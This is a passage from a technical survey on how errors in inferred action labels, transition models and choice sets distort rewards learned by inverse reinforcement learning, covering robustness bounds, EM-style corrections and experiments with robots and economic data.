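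This result is useful because it requires only that the right label be the most common one in each state. However, while it applies when people's less frequent choices are mistakes, it does not apply under the economists' reading, where someone may often take an action that an optimal planner would avoid. It also covers only the environment in which the learner observed the behaviour. In the earlier oven-glove example, the most common action remained the most common after every label error, but the learner still chose wrongly when it had to weigh the gloves against two other jobs.

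### Errors in how the world works

Learning a reward also requires knowing what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any ε below 0.5, the standard models are not ε-robust to any error in the transition probabilities, however small.

In one example, a software agent moves on a grid. On a slippery floor, the action "right" moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for each of these moves, while another subtracts 1 point for moving straight right and gives 2 points for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so if each leftward move has the opposite score to its rightward counterpart, the agent behaves identically under either reward. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, it does better going right under the first reward and left under the second. A learner that mistakes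 a slippery floor for a dry one can therefore infer the opposite of the true reward.

Even a small mistake can cause a large error in the reward, because the amounts that cancel out can be arbitrarily large. The discount factor has the same problem. If γ is 0.9, a bonus of 9 points tonight exactly cancels a penalty of 10 points tomorrow. If γ is really 0.91, the two leave a net penalty of 0.1 points. With a bonus of 9,000 and a penalty of 10,000, the net penalty would be 100, which could outweigh everything else in the reward.

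Rewards that depend only on the current state and action have the same problem. Limiting the size of the rewards does help, because it also limits what remains when the amounts fail to cancel.

Transition errors are a particular concern when the same learned model of the world is used both to infer the actions and to fit the reward. Suppose the model correctly predicts that pushing opens the door 90% of the time, but predicts that waiting opens it 65% of the time instead of 60%. The door opens 66% of the time in the video, so a labeller that chooses the pushing rate that best fits this will estimate 4% instead of the true 20%. The IRL algorithm then uses the same faulty model to calculate how much pushing helps. It infers that an open door is worth 12.7 units less to the woman than a shut one, when the true figure is 4.6.

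Most of that error comes from the labels. The figure would be 10.6 if the IRL step used the correct transition probabilities but the wrong rate of pushing, and 5.5 if it used the correct rate but the wrong probabilities. If the door were all she cared about, the STARC distance would be 0 in each case, because she would still prefer it shut. But if she also likes fresh air, an assistant using the inferred reward would give up far too much of it to keep the cat in.

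### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with a negative result too. They describe the reward by a set of numbers, θ, and measure the learner's error as the squared distance between the true and inferred values. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the person's action probabilities exactly and grows as the predictions get worse:

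KL = Σ over actions [ true probability × ln(true probability / assumed probability) ]

When actions can vary continuously, a tiny divergence between the learner's model and the person can provably go with a large reward error. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as we like, but for whom the squared distance between the true and inferred rewards is more than half its maximum. Every action in the demonstrations is the one this person is most likely to take, so the error doesn't depend on unusual demonstrations.

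In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She gets more reward for low numbers if θ is near 0 and for high numbers if θ is near 1. Her θ is near 0, but she greatly overvalues a tiny range of numbers around 1. In the only demonstration, she picks 1, so the learner infers that θ is near 1.

Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the data and vanish for nearby actions. Labelling software can produce odd spikes, as the clustered speeds in the NGSIM data show, but the invented bias also appears only when the person has a particular reward. An IDM's errors depend on the video and its training, so the person's reward can affect them only through what she does. The invented case is therefore a poor guide to label errors. The example of the nearly indifferent woman with the pan is a better guide, because a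 constant 1% miss rate is enough to reverse her inferred preference.

Their main result is a limit on the average reward error:

average of ‖θ inferred − θ true‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average divergence gives more weight to states the person is in more often. The bound requires the policies to be strongly log-concave with constant c, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, must bend downwards everywhere by at least c. Hong and colleagues explain the idea with someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla. Raising the reward of chocolate should never make her switch to vanilla. Their counterexample is a grid where going up is the best action when a parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

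For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two actions, the amount of bend is the probability of one action times the probability of the other. We can therefore test the bound on the earlier kitchen examples, taking c as the smallest bend between the true and inferred preferences:

| Action and its true share | Share in the labels | KL divergence | c | Bound on squared error | Actual squared error |
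|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing, 55% | 44% | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.197 | 0.195 |
| Steel wool, 1% | 5.9% | 0.057 | 0.0099 | 11.5 | 3.3 |
| Steel wool, 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.26 | 0.0001 | About 5,300 | 39 |

The bound is almost exact for the woman with a weak preference, but too loose to be useful for the cook who almost never uses steel wool. The actual error in the cook's reward is also large, because the cook's strong aversion has mostly disappeared from the labels.

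The log-concavity assumption covers the real behaviour as well as the learner's model, and labels from an IDM break it. As the woman's liking for scrubbing grows, the share of "soak" labels falls towards the IDM's miss rate and levels off, whereas a log-concave curve would have to keep falling. With unlimited data, though, the same bound holds if only the learner's model is log-concave. The true reward fits the labels worse than a perfect model would by exactly the KL divergence, and c limits how far a better-fitting reward can be from the true one.

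### What Hong and colleagues found in their experiments

Hong and colleagues first tested reward learning in three small gridworlds. A simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer spot worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about the future. The learner assumed neither bias and had to infer how much the goal was worth. Its error rose smoothly with the size of the bias, and small divergences between its model and the person's actual behavior went with small reward errors.

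The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position. One set of simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and another was still learning the game.

In the last experiment, ten people played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to copy all ten and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then gave the learner different behavioural models, starting with near-optimal play and mixing in more and more of the copied policy. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell as the model got closer to the copied policy.

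This is direct evidence about rewards, which is rare in this field. The absence of sudden large errors earlier in the series is the informative result, because the learner was bound to do well at the end, when its model matched the behaviour exactly. However, every experiment inferred a single number from correctly recorded actions. A reward for housework would have many parts, and a labelling error could make one part look like another.

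### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups to support the claim that reward inference can be "highly brittle" when the behavioural model is wrong. Hong and colleagues are optimistic, concluding that better models of people will lead to better inferred rewards, but Skalse and Abate think that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult.

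The results differ partly because the papers measure error differently. In the example with the 10 points, the squared distance between the two women's rewards is only 0.0002, but the STARC distance is 1. Skalse and Abate object to the squared distance for this reason. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist, but say they didn't measure how well a robot would perform with the inferred reward because some new environments magnify even small errors in it. They therefore couldn't put a limit on performance without knowing where the robot will work.

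The papers also differ on whether the data identify a single reward. Hong and colleagues assume that they do and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. It explains an apparent contradiction over transition probabilities, where Hong and colleagues derive another reassuring limit:

average KL divergence ≤ [ 2 × number of actions × largest reward / (1 − γ)² ] × transition error

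The assumption rules out the counterexamples from Skalse and Abate, which all rely on different rewards that explain the same behaviour. The limit is also very loose. The gridworlds had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a γ of 0.98, so a transition error of 0.01 allows a divergence of up to 750. The limit on the reward error is 2/c times that, whereas the largest squared error possible in those experiments was 9. The experiments therefore give much better grounds for optimism than this formula does.

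Skalse and Abate also complain that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it usually holds. The assumption is harder to satisfy when the reward has many parts, because it has to hold in every state and for every parameter. A choice about a dirty pan may reveal nothing about how much someone likes to taste the soup, in which case the curve for that parameter is flat and c is zero. A version of the assumption that pooled evidence from different states would be more realistic.

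Hong and colleagues' objection to contrived worst cases also applies to Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper, which came later. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that one bad case is enough to violate their definition, even if the learner would do well for most rewards. They suggest a version based on how likely a large error is.

The average error can also be large. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases in small random environments, in a gridworld and in a driving task. When the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial guess. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

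I think label errors fall between the cases in the two papers. They are not adversarial, and they often leave the most common action unchanged. But they can be concentrated in a few situations, such as hard braking, that contribute little to an average over all states but provide most of the evidence about an important preference. Kitchen video is also usually consistent with more than one reward. For weak or moderate preferences in a familiar environment, I expect the reward error to grow gradually with the label error. I would not rely on this for strong aversions or a new environment.

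Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give some support for this middle position in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a known limit on the size of the weights. They measure error as the true reward a policy loses by following the inferred reward. If the demonstrator doesn't behave as the model assumes, their guarantees still hold, but with an additional error proportional to how far her behaviour falls short of optimal.

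For an IDM, that shortfall is roughly the reward the woman would lose if she took the labelled actions instead of her real ones. Confusing two actions with similar results therefore adds little error. The comparison is rough because the states in the video still come from her real actions.

### When the right action is not on the list

An IDM can only assign labels from the set of actions its designers gave it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a learner is wrong about a person's options. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed the cheaper one beside it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

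They tested this in four simulated grids containing lava and a goal. Each option was a complete path across the grid. The simulated person picked the best path on her list, and the robot inferred her reward from a different list. They then compared the robot's performance with what it would have achieved using the correct list. The average loss depended heavily on how the lists differed:

| Where the best path is | How the robot's list compares with the person's | Average loss of reward |
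|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Has all her options and some extra ones | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Leaves out some options and adds others | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Has all her options and some extra ones | 0.228 |
| Only on the robot's list | Leaves out some options and adds others | 2.059 |

A negative loss means that the wrong list happened to help. The median loss was zero in every row, so the high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These happen when the person's choice is the worst path on the robot's list. In one case, she had only two paths, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out her other path but included shorter paths with less lava than the one she took, so the robot inferred that she preferred more lava and longer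 paths.

Freedman and colleagues set aside cases where the person does something that isn't on the robot's list of possible actions, reasoning that the robot would detect this and could switch to a safe default behaviour. An IDM removes this safeguard because it gives every action a label from its own list. For example, the navigation IDM that was never trained on standing still labelled every pause as a movement, and those labels would all have looked possible.

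Suppose the woman puts the pan in the dishwasher on 60 of 100 evenings, scrubs it on 30 and soaks it on 10. The IDM can label actions only as scrubbing or soaking, and it labels the dishwasher evenings as soaks because the pan disappears from view and is clean the next day. This produces 70 soak labels and 30 scrub labels. She prefers scrubbing to soaking by three to one, but if the dishwasher breaks down, an assistant that uses the inferred reward will leave her pans to soak.

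Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a longer list, since the largest losses occurred when the robot's list left out some of the person's options. For an IDM, the list would include actions such as waiting and using the dishwasher, and perhaps a label for anything the IDM doesn't recognise. But the list can also be too long, as when a learner assumes the person could have scrubbed on an evening when she had no washing-up liquid.

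## Does modelling the labelling errors repair the inferred reward?

Most of the reward learners described so far treat a guessed action as if someone had recorded it. A learner can instead treat the action as hidden and weight each action the person might have taken by how well it fits the video. Researchers have tested this method on inferred rewards, mostly with robots that watch a single task. It usually helps, but it depends on accurate information about how actions produce frames or labels.

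### Treating the action as hidden

The woman who scrubs her pan on 55% of evenings appeared to prefer soaking, because the IDM missed 20% of her scrubs and the labels showed scrubbing on only 44% of evenings. A learner that knows about the 20% can look for the preference that would produce those labels:

P(label) = Σ over actions [ P(label | action) × P(action | reward) ]

Only real scrubs are labelled "scrub" in this example, so 0.44 = 0.8 × P(scrub), and the learner recovers P(scrub) = 55%. The first factor in the sum is the *observation model*, the probability of each observation given what the person actually did. For action labels, it is the confusion matrix. The economists' corrected likelihood for misclassified survey answers is the same formula with two possible answers.

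A demonstration with many steps needs a longer version. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, add up the probabilities of all the sequences of states and actions that could lie behind the observations:

P(observations | θ) = Σ P(s₁) × ∏ O(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ) × π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

θ stands for the reward weights, O is the observation model, π is the Boltzmann-rational policy for those weights, and T gives the transition probabilities (the last step has no T). A sequence adds little to the sum if it makes the observations unlikely, if the person in it acts against her reward, or if the pan in it behaves in an unlikely way. Ordinary IRL is the special case in which O is 1 for the labelled state and action and 0 for everything else.

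The three factors can compensate for one another. If the woman's back hides the sink, O doesn't distinguish scrubbing from soaking, but T makes soaking implausible if the pan is clean a minute later. If the later frames don't help either, the learner falls back on π, which reflects what it has inferred about her from evenings when the view was clearer.

The sum usually has too many terms to calculate in full. With 10 states and 5 actions, a 20-step demonstration has up to 50²⁰ possible sequences. The methods below therefore search for the plausible sequences or draw a random sample of them.

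### Relabelling until the answer settles

The door example is small enough to work through by hand. If the learner knows that the door opens 90% of the time when the woman pushes and 60% when she waits, the 66% on film gives her true rate of pushing:

share of pushes = (0.66 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 20%

But the calculation needs a lot of video. With 250 attempts at the door, sampling error in the opening rate is typically about 0.03, which is enough to move the estimated share of pushes by 0.10. The estimate could easily be 10% or 30%. At 10%, an open door would appear to be worth 7.3 units less to her than a shut one, and at 30%, 2.8 units less, when the true figure is 4.6. The learner needs about sixteen times as many attempts to estimate her pushing rate as precisely as it could from recorded actions.

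Most problems have no such simple formula. A common substitute is *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a general method for fitting models when some of the data are hidden. It alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current estimate of the person's policy to calculate the probability of each hidden action. The M-step refits the policy to those probabilities, so a 70% chance of a push counts as 0.7 of a push.

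For the door, this means relabelling the video with the newly estimated policy as the last term in Bayes' rule. The IDM trained on impatient people, who push 80% of the time, gives a first estimate of 73.6%. Using 73.6% in Bayes' rule gives 67.2%, and using 67.2% gives 61.3%. The estimate approaches the true 20% slowly, because each outcome reveals little about whether she pushed. It is still 37% after ten rounds and takes more than 40 rounds to come within one percentage point of 20%. A researcher who stopped as soon as a round changed the estimate by less than one percentage point would report 29%.

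This works only if the labels stay as probabilities. BCO(α) also relabels its demonstrations as its policy improves, but it records only the most probable action. If its IDM is first trained on random practice in which the agent pushes half the time, it labels every open door "push" and every shut door "wait", so the woman appears to push 66% of the time. With 66% as the prior in Bayes' rule, "push" is still the more likely label for an open door and "wait" for a shut one, so the labels don't change and the estimate stays at 66%.

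No version of the method can separate two actions that have the same effects. If the door opened 66% of the time whether she pushed or waited, the outcome would carry no information, and the E-step would return whatever policy it started with. An initial guess of 80% would stay at 80% for ever. (In the formula above, the denominator would be zero.)

In IRL, the M-step fits a reward instead of a separate pushing rate for each situation. This can be an advantage because one set of reward weights has to explain all of the person's choices, so clear footage of some choices helps infer the hidden ones.

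### Robots that watched with part of the action missing

In *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016) tried EM on a task in which people sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour. Half the balls were soft clay, standing in for ripe fruit, and the rest were hard. A motion-capture system and a camera recorded where each ball went but missed an important detail, how firmly the person gripped it.

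The only sign of the grip was that gentle handling took longer on average. The researchers included the previous action's duration in the state and gave the learner the relationship between grip and duration. They considered filling in each missing action with the most likely one, but rejected this because it fails when outcomes are fairly random or when two actions have similar effects.

Each method learned a reward from one person sorting the 24 balls once, and a robot arm then sorted balls according to that reward:

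| What the learner did about the grip | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the hidden part | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Used IRL*, an earlier method for partly hidden demonstrations | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Used EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Received the true grips | 23 | 1 | 0 |

EM completely repaired the robot's behaviour, but it inferred a different reward from the learner with the true grips. In each of the bottom two rows, the reward weights add up to about 1. The learner with the true grips gave almost all of the weight to handling clay balls gently, split evenly between the red ones (0.50) and the green ones (0.50). EM gave 0.37 to handling the red ones gently, 0.01 to handling the green ones gently, and 0.62 to putting balls in bins. Some of this difference may be the harmless kind of ambiguity, since both rewards led to the same grips. But the two rewards imply very different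 things about how much the sorter cared about the green balls.

Bogert and colleagues also simulated a drone watching a fugitive cross a grid partly hidden by forest. They knew the true reward, so they could calculate the *inverse learning error*, which is the value lost by following the best policy for the learned reward, measured by the true reward and summed over all states. With enough demonstrations, EM's error fell to zero, while the error of the method that ignored the hidden stretches stayed well above zero. An error of zero means only that the learned reward leads to equally good behaviour in that environment.

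Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, extended EM from missing observations to noisy ones. Their learner was a robot that had to reach a goal without being seen by a patrolling robot. It stayed hidden and, most of the time, could only hear the patroller. The sound of a moving robot falls off with the square of its distance, so the learner can use loudness to estimate where the patroller is, and changes in loudness to estimate whether it is approaching. Both the state and the action remain uncertain. The E-step weights each possible patrol route by how well it explains the sounds and how likely the patroller would be to take it, using random sampling to avoid listing every route.

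Much like an ordinary labeller, the comparison method picks the single state and action that best explain the sound at each moment, then runs IRL as if those states and actions had been recorded directly. In trials with physical robots, the learner using EM got past the patroller in 7 of 10 runs, the learner using the comparison method in 4, and an intruder that set off at a random moment in 1. The difference between 7 and 4 could easily be due to chance, but in simulations EM also had the lower inverse learning error as the noise increased.

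### MMAP-BIRL in the forest and at the conveyor belt

EM can settle on an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Bogert and colleagues restarted it from ten random sets of weights in their simulation. Suresh and Doshi's method, MMAP-BIRL, adjusts the reward weights directly instead of alternating between two steps. It raises the long likelihood above, multiplied by a prior that favours some weights over others. When something blocks the camera, the method searches forwards and backwards in time to rule out most of what the camera might have recorded, then adds up the probabilities of the remaining candidates.

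Their first test was a similar fugitive problem called Forestworld, on a 4 × 4 grid. The fugitive wants to reach a safe square and avoid two others, and each move has a 10% chance of going astray. Because of a hidden tunnel beside the goal, when the fugitive arrives there, the drone's sensors have a 30% chance of showing it still in the previous square. The researchers hid between 10% and 40% of each demonstration, with and without this noise, and separately varied the noise from 20% to 45% with nothing hidden. MMAP-BIRL had a much lower inverse learning error than EM, and its error rose less steeply as the hidden share or the noise increased.

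The second test used a real camera. A Sawyer robot arm watched a person at a conveyor belt inspect onions and throw the blemished ones into a bin. Suresh and Doshi estimated that the vision software was wrong about 30% of the time, partly because changes in the light affected how blemishes looked. They used this figure as the learner's observation model. People walking past the camera hid an average of four states in each of the 12 demonstrations.

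Sawyer then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy. With MMAP-BIRL, 23 of the 25 onions it binned were blemished (precision 0.92), and it binned 23 of the 30 blemished onions (recall 0.77). With EM, 16 of the 26 onions it binned were blemished (precision 0.62), and it binned 16 of the 25 blemished onions (recall 0.64). MMAP-BIRL also had the lower inverse learning error on the human demonstrations. That error is measured against the true reward, which is unknown for a person, so the sorting results are easier to interpret.

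These experiments provide limited evidence about the value of modelling errors, because Suresh and Doshi compared two methods that used the same observation model, one of them EM, and didn't include a learner that took the noisy data at face value. Most of the noise also affected the state, such as where the fugitive was or whether an onion was blemished. The likelihood treats wrong actions in the same way, but these experiments did little to test that part of it.

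### Making fewer errors in the first place

The vision software in the onion experiment included SA-Net, a neural network that Soans, Asali and colleagues (2019) built to supply IRL with states and actions. It takes three successive frames from a depth camera, which records the distance to each point as well as its colour, and outputs the state and action together. It learns from frames of the task itself that people have labelled, unlike an IDM trained on a robot's own practice. For a patrol task, the training data included about 60,000 labelled sets of frames.

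SA-Net recognised 99% of actions in held-out frames of a robot arm moving objects, and 91% when the researchers ran it live on a physical arm. In the patrol task, where it had only four actions to choose from, it recognised 95% of actions with distractions such as dim light and boxes of a similar colour, but 46% when about half of the robot was covered.

Soans and colleagues then measured the effect of better labels on an IRL method that treated them as correct. As in the earlier patrol experiment, the learner watched patrolling robots and tried to get past them. In 30 runs with each labeller, it succeeded 63% of the time with SA-Net's labels and 44% with labels from an older method that tracked a coloured box on each robot. SA-Net was better at recognising both states and actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better action labels. It also measures the learner's success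 rather than the inferred reward.

More cameras help with occlusion. In *MVSA-Net*, Asali, Doshi and Sun (2023) filmed onion sorting from the front, the side and above, and trained a network to give more weight to whichever view was most useful at each moment. It recognised 98% of actions, compared with 80% to 94% for SA-Net with a single camera. It was much less accurate at judging whether an onion was blemished, at 68%, but still better than the best single camera, at 59%.

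The researchers gave the labels from ten human demonstrations to an ordinary IRL algorithm. The learned policy chose the same action as the expert 97.9% of the time with three cameras and 83.3% with the overhead camera alone. The overhead camera was the worst of the three at recognising actions but the best at spotting blemishes, so it isn't obvious whether it was an easy or a hard baseline for the three cameras to beat.

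The labels were wrong about blemishes 32% of the time, yet the policy learned from them was right 97.9% of the time. This is probably because binning can still be the most common response to onions labelled "blemished" when many of those labels are wrong, which is enough for the learned policy to choose it. For the same reason, matching actions is a lenient test. The labels could make the sorter seem much less particular about blemishes than they really were without changing the score.

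### Choices that nobody recorded

All of these methods start with some knowledge of how actions affect the world or the camera, which economists often lack. For example, voters can see what a state government spends, but not how hard the governor works. In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices*, Hu and Xin (2019) worked out when data on outcomes alone are enough to recover the choices, the effects of the choices and the preferences behind them.

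With two possible choices, their formula for how often people in a given state choose the first one is the door calculation in other symbols:

pₜ = (μₜ₊₁ − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

Here μₜ₊₁ is the average next state in the data, m₁ is the average after the first choice, and m₀ is the average after the second. For the door, these are 0.66, 0.90 and 0.60. Hu and Xin, by contrast, don't assume that m₀ and m₁ are known.

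They get these from changes in behaviour over time. A manager close to retirement may put in less effort than one in mid-career, while the effect of an hour's effort on the company stays the same. If companies in the same position then do worse under managers close to retirement, the change must come from the managers' choices. The average, variance and lopsidedness of the next state in two periods give six equations, which are enough to find six unknowns: m₀, m₁, the choice rate in each period, and the variance and lopsidedness of random events.

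The method needs several things to be true:

- The next state depends only on the present state and the choice, and in the same way in both periods.
- The choice moves the average of the next state but doesn't change the random variation around it.
- People in the same state choose differently in the two periods, enough to change the average next state. The data can confirm this.
- The researcher knows which choice leads to the higher average. Otherwise the equations separate two kinds of behaviour without revealing which is which.

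When people's circumstances have no end date, their behaviour in a given state may not change over time. Something else then has to change how people choose without changing the effects of those choices. For the woman with the pan, that might be expecting guests, if it makes her scrub more often but doesn't affect how well scrubbing works.

The door fails the second condition because it can only be open or shut. For states like this, Hu and Xin's method needs two outcomes that both depend on the choice but are otherwise unrelated, so that each is an independent measurement of what she did. In the kitchen, the two outcomes might be whether the pan ends up clean and whether the sponge ends up wet. With only one outcome, the data alone don't determine the choices, and the researcher has to rely on assumptions about how people make decisions.

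Hu and Xin's simulations provide direct evidence about rewards. They simulated 10,000 people over ten periods, with a true reward of 0.8 per unit of the state and a true penalty of 0.3 for effort, and gave their method only the states. Across four versions of the simulation, the average estimate was 5% to 10% too high for the reward and 10% to 17% too high for the penalty. When the state could take only two values, the penalty estimates averaged 0.33 but had a standard deviation of 0.23, so a single estimate would be nearly useless.

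They also studied 142 US governors between 1950 and 2000 who could not stand for re-election. The state was the logarithm of government spending per person, and the hidden choice was between making an effort and shirking. The estimated chance of shirking rose from 60% in the first year of the term to 78% in the fourth. It was much higher for governors in their first term (82%, rising to 97%) than for those whom voters had already re-elected once (34%, rising to 55%).

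Nobody could check these figures against what the governors did. "Effort" here means whichever hidden choice leads to higher spending, so a governor who worked hard to spend less would count as shirking. If budgets tend to tighten late in a term for other reasons, the first condition fails and the method will wrongly attribute the tightening to a loss of motivation. The preference estimates were also imprecise. For example, the estimated basic cost of effort was 0, with a standard error of about 4.

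Many video datasets have a few recorded actions and many missing ones. In a revised version of the paper, *Identification and estimation of dynamic structural models with unobserved choices*, Hu and Xin (2020) extend their results to choices that are only partly unavailable.

### When the observation model is wrong

A correction can be very sensitive to the error rates it uses. The cook who uses steel wool in 1% of washes appears to use it in 5.9%, because the IDM has error rates of 5% in each direction. Correcting with those rates brings the figure back to 1%. If the researcher assumes a false-alarm rate of 4% instead, the corrected figure is 2.1%, about twice the true rate. If the researcher assumes 6%, false alarms alone would produce more steel-wool labels than were observed, so the best-fitting estimate is that the cook never uses steel wool. The inferred aversion is then as large as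 the method allows.

Using one error rate for every situation can also increase the distortion. The woman who scrubs 60% of the time by day and by night appeared to scrub 60% by day and 42% by night, because the IDM missed 30% of scrubs in dim light. A researcher who corrects both figures with the average miss rate of 15% will get 71% and 49%, which widens the false gap from 18 percentage points to about 21. The corrections that Meyer and Mittag tested failed in the same way.

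The likelihood needs the probability of the frames given an action, but an IDM gives the probability of an action given the frames, which also depends on the habits of the people it was trained on. For an open door, the IDM trained on impatient people gives odds of 6 to 1 in favour of a push. A factor of 4 comes from how often impatient people push, and only a factor of 1.5 comes from the frames. If the E-step uses the IDM's odds as the likelihood, it counts the habit again in every round, and the estimated push rate climbs from 80% towards 100% instead of falling towards 20%.

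The remedy is to divide each of the IDM's probabilities by how often its training policy took that action in that state. For the open door, this gives 0.857/0.8 and 0.143/0.2, which are in the ratio 1.5 to 1, the same as the true ratio of 90% to 60%. The method requires a record of how often the training policy took each action in each state, and it can't help with actions the policy never took.

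The likelihood also assumes that, given the true states and actions, errors at different moments are independent, but real errors often come in runs. If a shadow across the sink makes ten consecutive frames misleading, the likelihood counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence, and the learner will assign far too much confidence to the reward it infers.

Since few people know their labeller's error rates, it would be useful to learn them from the same video. For a single choice, the labels alone are not enough to do this. If 44% of the woman's labels are scrubs, she may scrub on 44% of evenings with a perfect labeller, or on 55% with a labeller that misses a fifth of her scrubs. Both cases produce the same data, so the learner needs another source of information.

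RIMEO, the method that Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2022), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model*, introduced, uses the vision software's own confidence scores. It describes each observation by a few yes-or-no features, such as whether the onion is blemished, and assumes that each feature has a fixed chance of being right:

P(observation | truth) ≈ ∏ pⱼ for the features that are right × ∏ (1 − pⱼ) for those that are wrong

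The approach finds the values of pⱼ that reproduce the average confidence scores with as few other assumptions as possible, then runs an IRL method like Shahryari and Doshi's with the resulting observation model. Because different observations share the same features, what it learns about blemishes in one situation carries over to situations absent from the demonstrations.

Arora and colleagues tested how much the observation model mattered by building a second version of RIMEO, called RIFOM, which estimates its observation model by assuming that the observations are correct. With video of a person sorting onions, RIMEO's learned policy eventually chose the expert's action in 96% of states and RIFOM's in about 70%. An ordinary IRL method that didn't model the noise did about as well as RIFOM, which suggests that using a poor observation model can be no better than ignoring the noise.

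The difference was smaller when a simulated robot sorted 24 onions, half of them blemished. RIMEO and RIFOM both caught 8 of the 12 blemished onions, but RIMEO threw away one good onion and RIFOM threw away three. In a second simulated task, the researchers corrupted two features of a patrolling robot's behaviour, moving forward and turning right, 30% of the time. This is one of the few tests with deliberate errors in the actions, and RIMEO again matched the expert's policy better than the alternatives.

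Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not be independent in practice, and that this may be one reason RIMEO's observation model wasn't fully accurate. For action labels from an IDM, the confidence scores are probably a bigger problem. They help only if they are lower when the label is more likely to be wrong. The IDM trained on impatient people infers a push from an open door with the same confidence whoever is in the video, so its scores don't indicate that the woman is more patient.

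## Does successful imitation show that the inferred reward is right?

Developers usually judge inferred action labels by training an agent to copy them and checking whether it can do the task. The labels often pass this test, but an agent can succeed after learning from labels that misrepresent what the demonstrator wanted, so its success is weaker evidence about a reward than it may seem. The experiments below concern imitated policies, and none compares an inferred reward with a true one.

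In VPT, the best-known early success, Baker and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on action labels inferred from Minecraft videos, and it could chop down trees and make crafting tables. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, and it crafted the pickaxe in about 2.5% of ten-minute games. An agent that started reinforcement learning without first imitating the videos got almost no reward. The policy evidently learned a lot about how to play from the inferred labels, which came from an IDM that was about 90% accurate on contractors' key presses. But Baker and colleagues chose the diamond pickaxe as the goal, so the policy's success in crafting it doesn't show what the players on YouTube wanted.

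### Why guessed labels are good for imitation

In *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026), Morin, Byeon and colleagues explain much of this success. They assume a few demonstrations with recorded actions and many without, all from the same expert. An IDM trained on the recorded actions can then label the rest for cloning, as in VPT. Alternatively, developers can pair the IDM with a video model that predicts the expert's next frame at each moment, and the IDM infers which action would lead to that frame. Mirror's planner works in a similar way. *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (2026) describes a robot system that trains the two models separately before joining them.

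Morin and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy if there is unlimited unlabelled video, the models are flexible enough and training finds the best fit:

P(action | state) = Σ over next states [ IDM(action | state, next state) × P(next state | state) ]

With unlimited video, the video model learns exactly how often each next state follows the expert's action. Drawing a next state from this model and then an action from the IDM gives the sum on the right. When the IDM labels the video instead, the next states occur in the same proportions, so a policy that copies the labels perfectly learns the same sum.

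In the door example, the door opens 66% of the time on film, and the IDM trained on impatient people infers a pushing rate of 73.6%. A perfect video model would generate an open door on 66% of the robot's attempts, so a robot using it with the same IDM would also push 73.6% of the time. Replacing the labels with a video model therefore doesn't remove the bias. Morin and colleagues avoid it because their IDM learns from the expert's own actions. With enough of that data, the sum recovers the expert's policy exactly.

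They also prove a limit on how far errors in the IDM can carry over to the policy:

average KL(expert's policy ‖ learned policy) ≤ average KL(correct IDM ‖ learned IDM)

The right side measures the combined error in actions and next states. This is the sum of the error in the actions and the error in the next states given those actions. Neither part can be negative, so the error in the actions can't exceed the total. For the door, the IDM's divergence is 0.73 and the policy's is 0.63.

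An accurate IDM therefore guarantees an accurate copy, on average, but not an accurate reward. The cook uses steel wool in 1% of washes, but the labels show her using it in 5.9%. The divergence between those two policies is only about 0.03, and a robot that copied the labels would usually wash pans much as she does. Yet her inferred aversion to steel wool falls from 4.60 to 2.77.

### Why an IDM needs fewer labels than a policy

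Morin and colleagues give two reasons why an IDM learns from fewer labelled examples than direct cloning does, one of which is that the IDM's task is often simpler. In a maze, an IDM only has to infer the action "right" from the agent's move one square to the right, while a policy has to learn the way out from every square.

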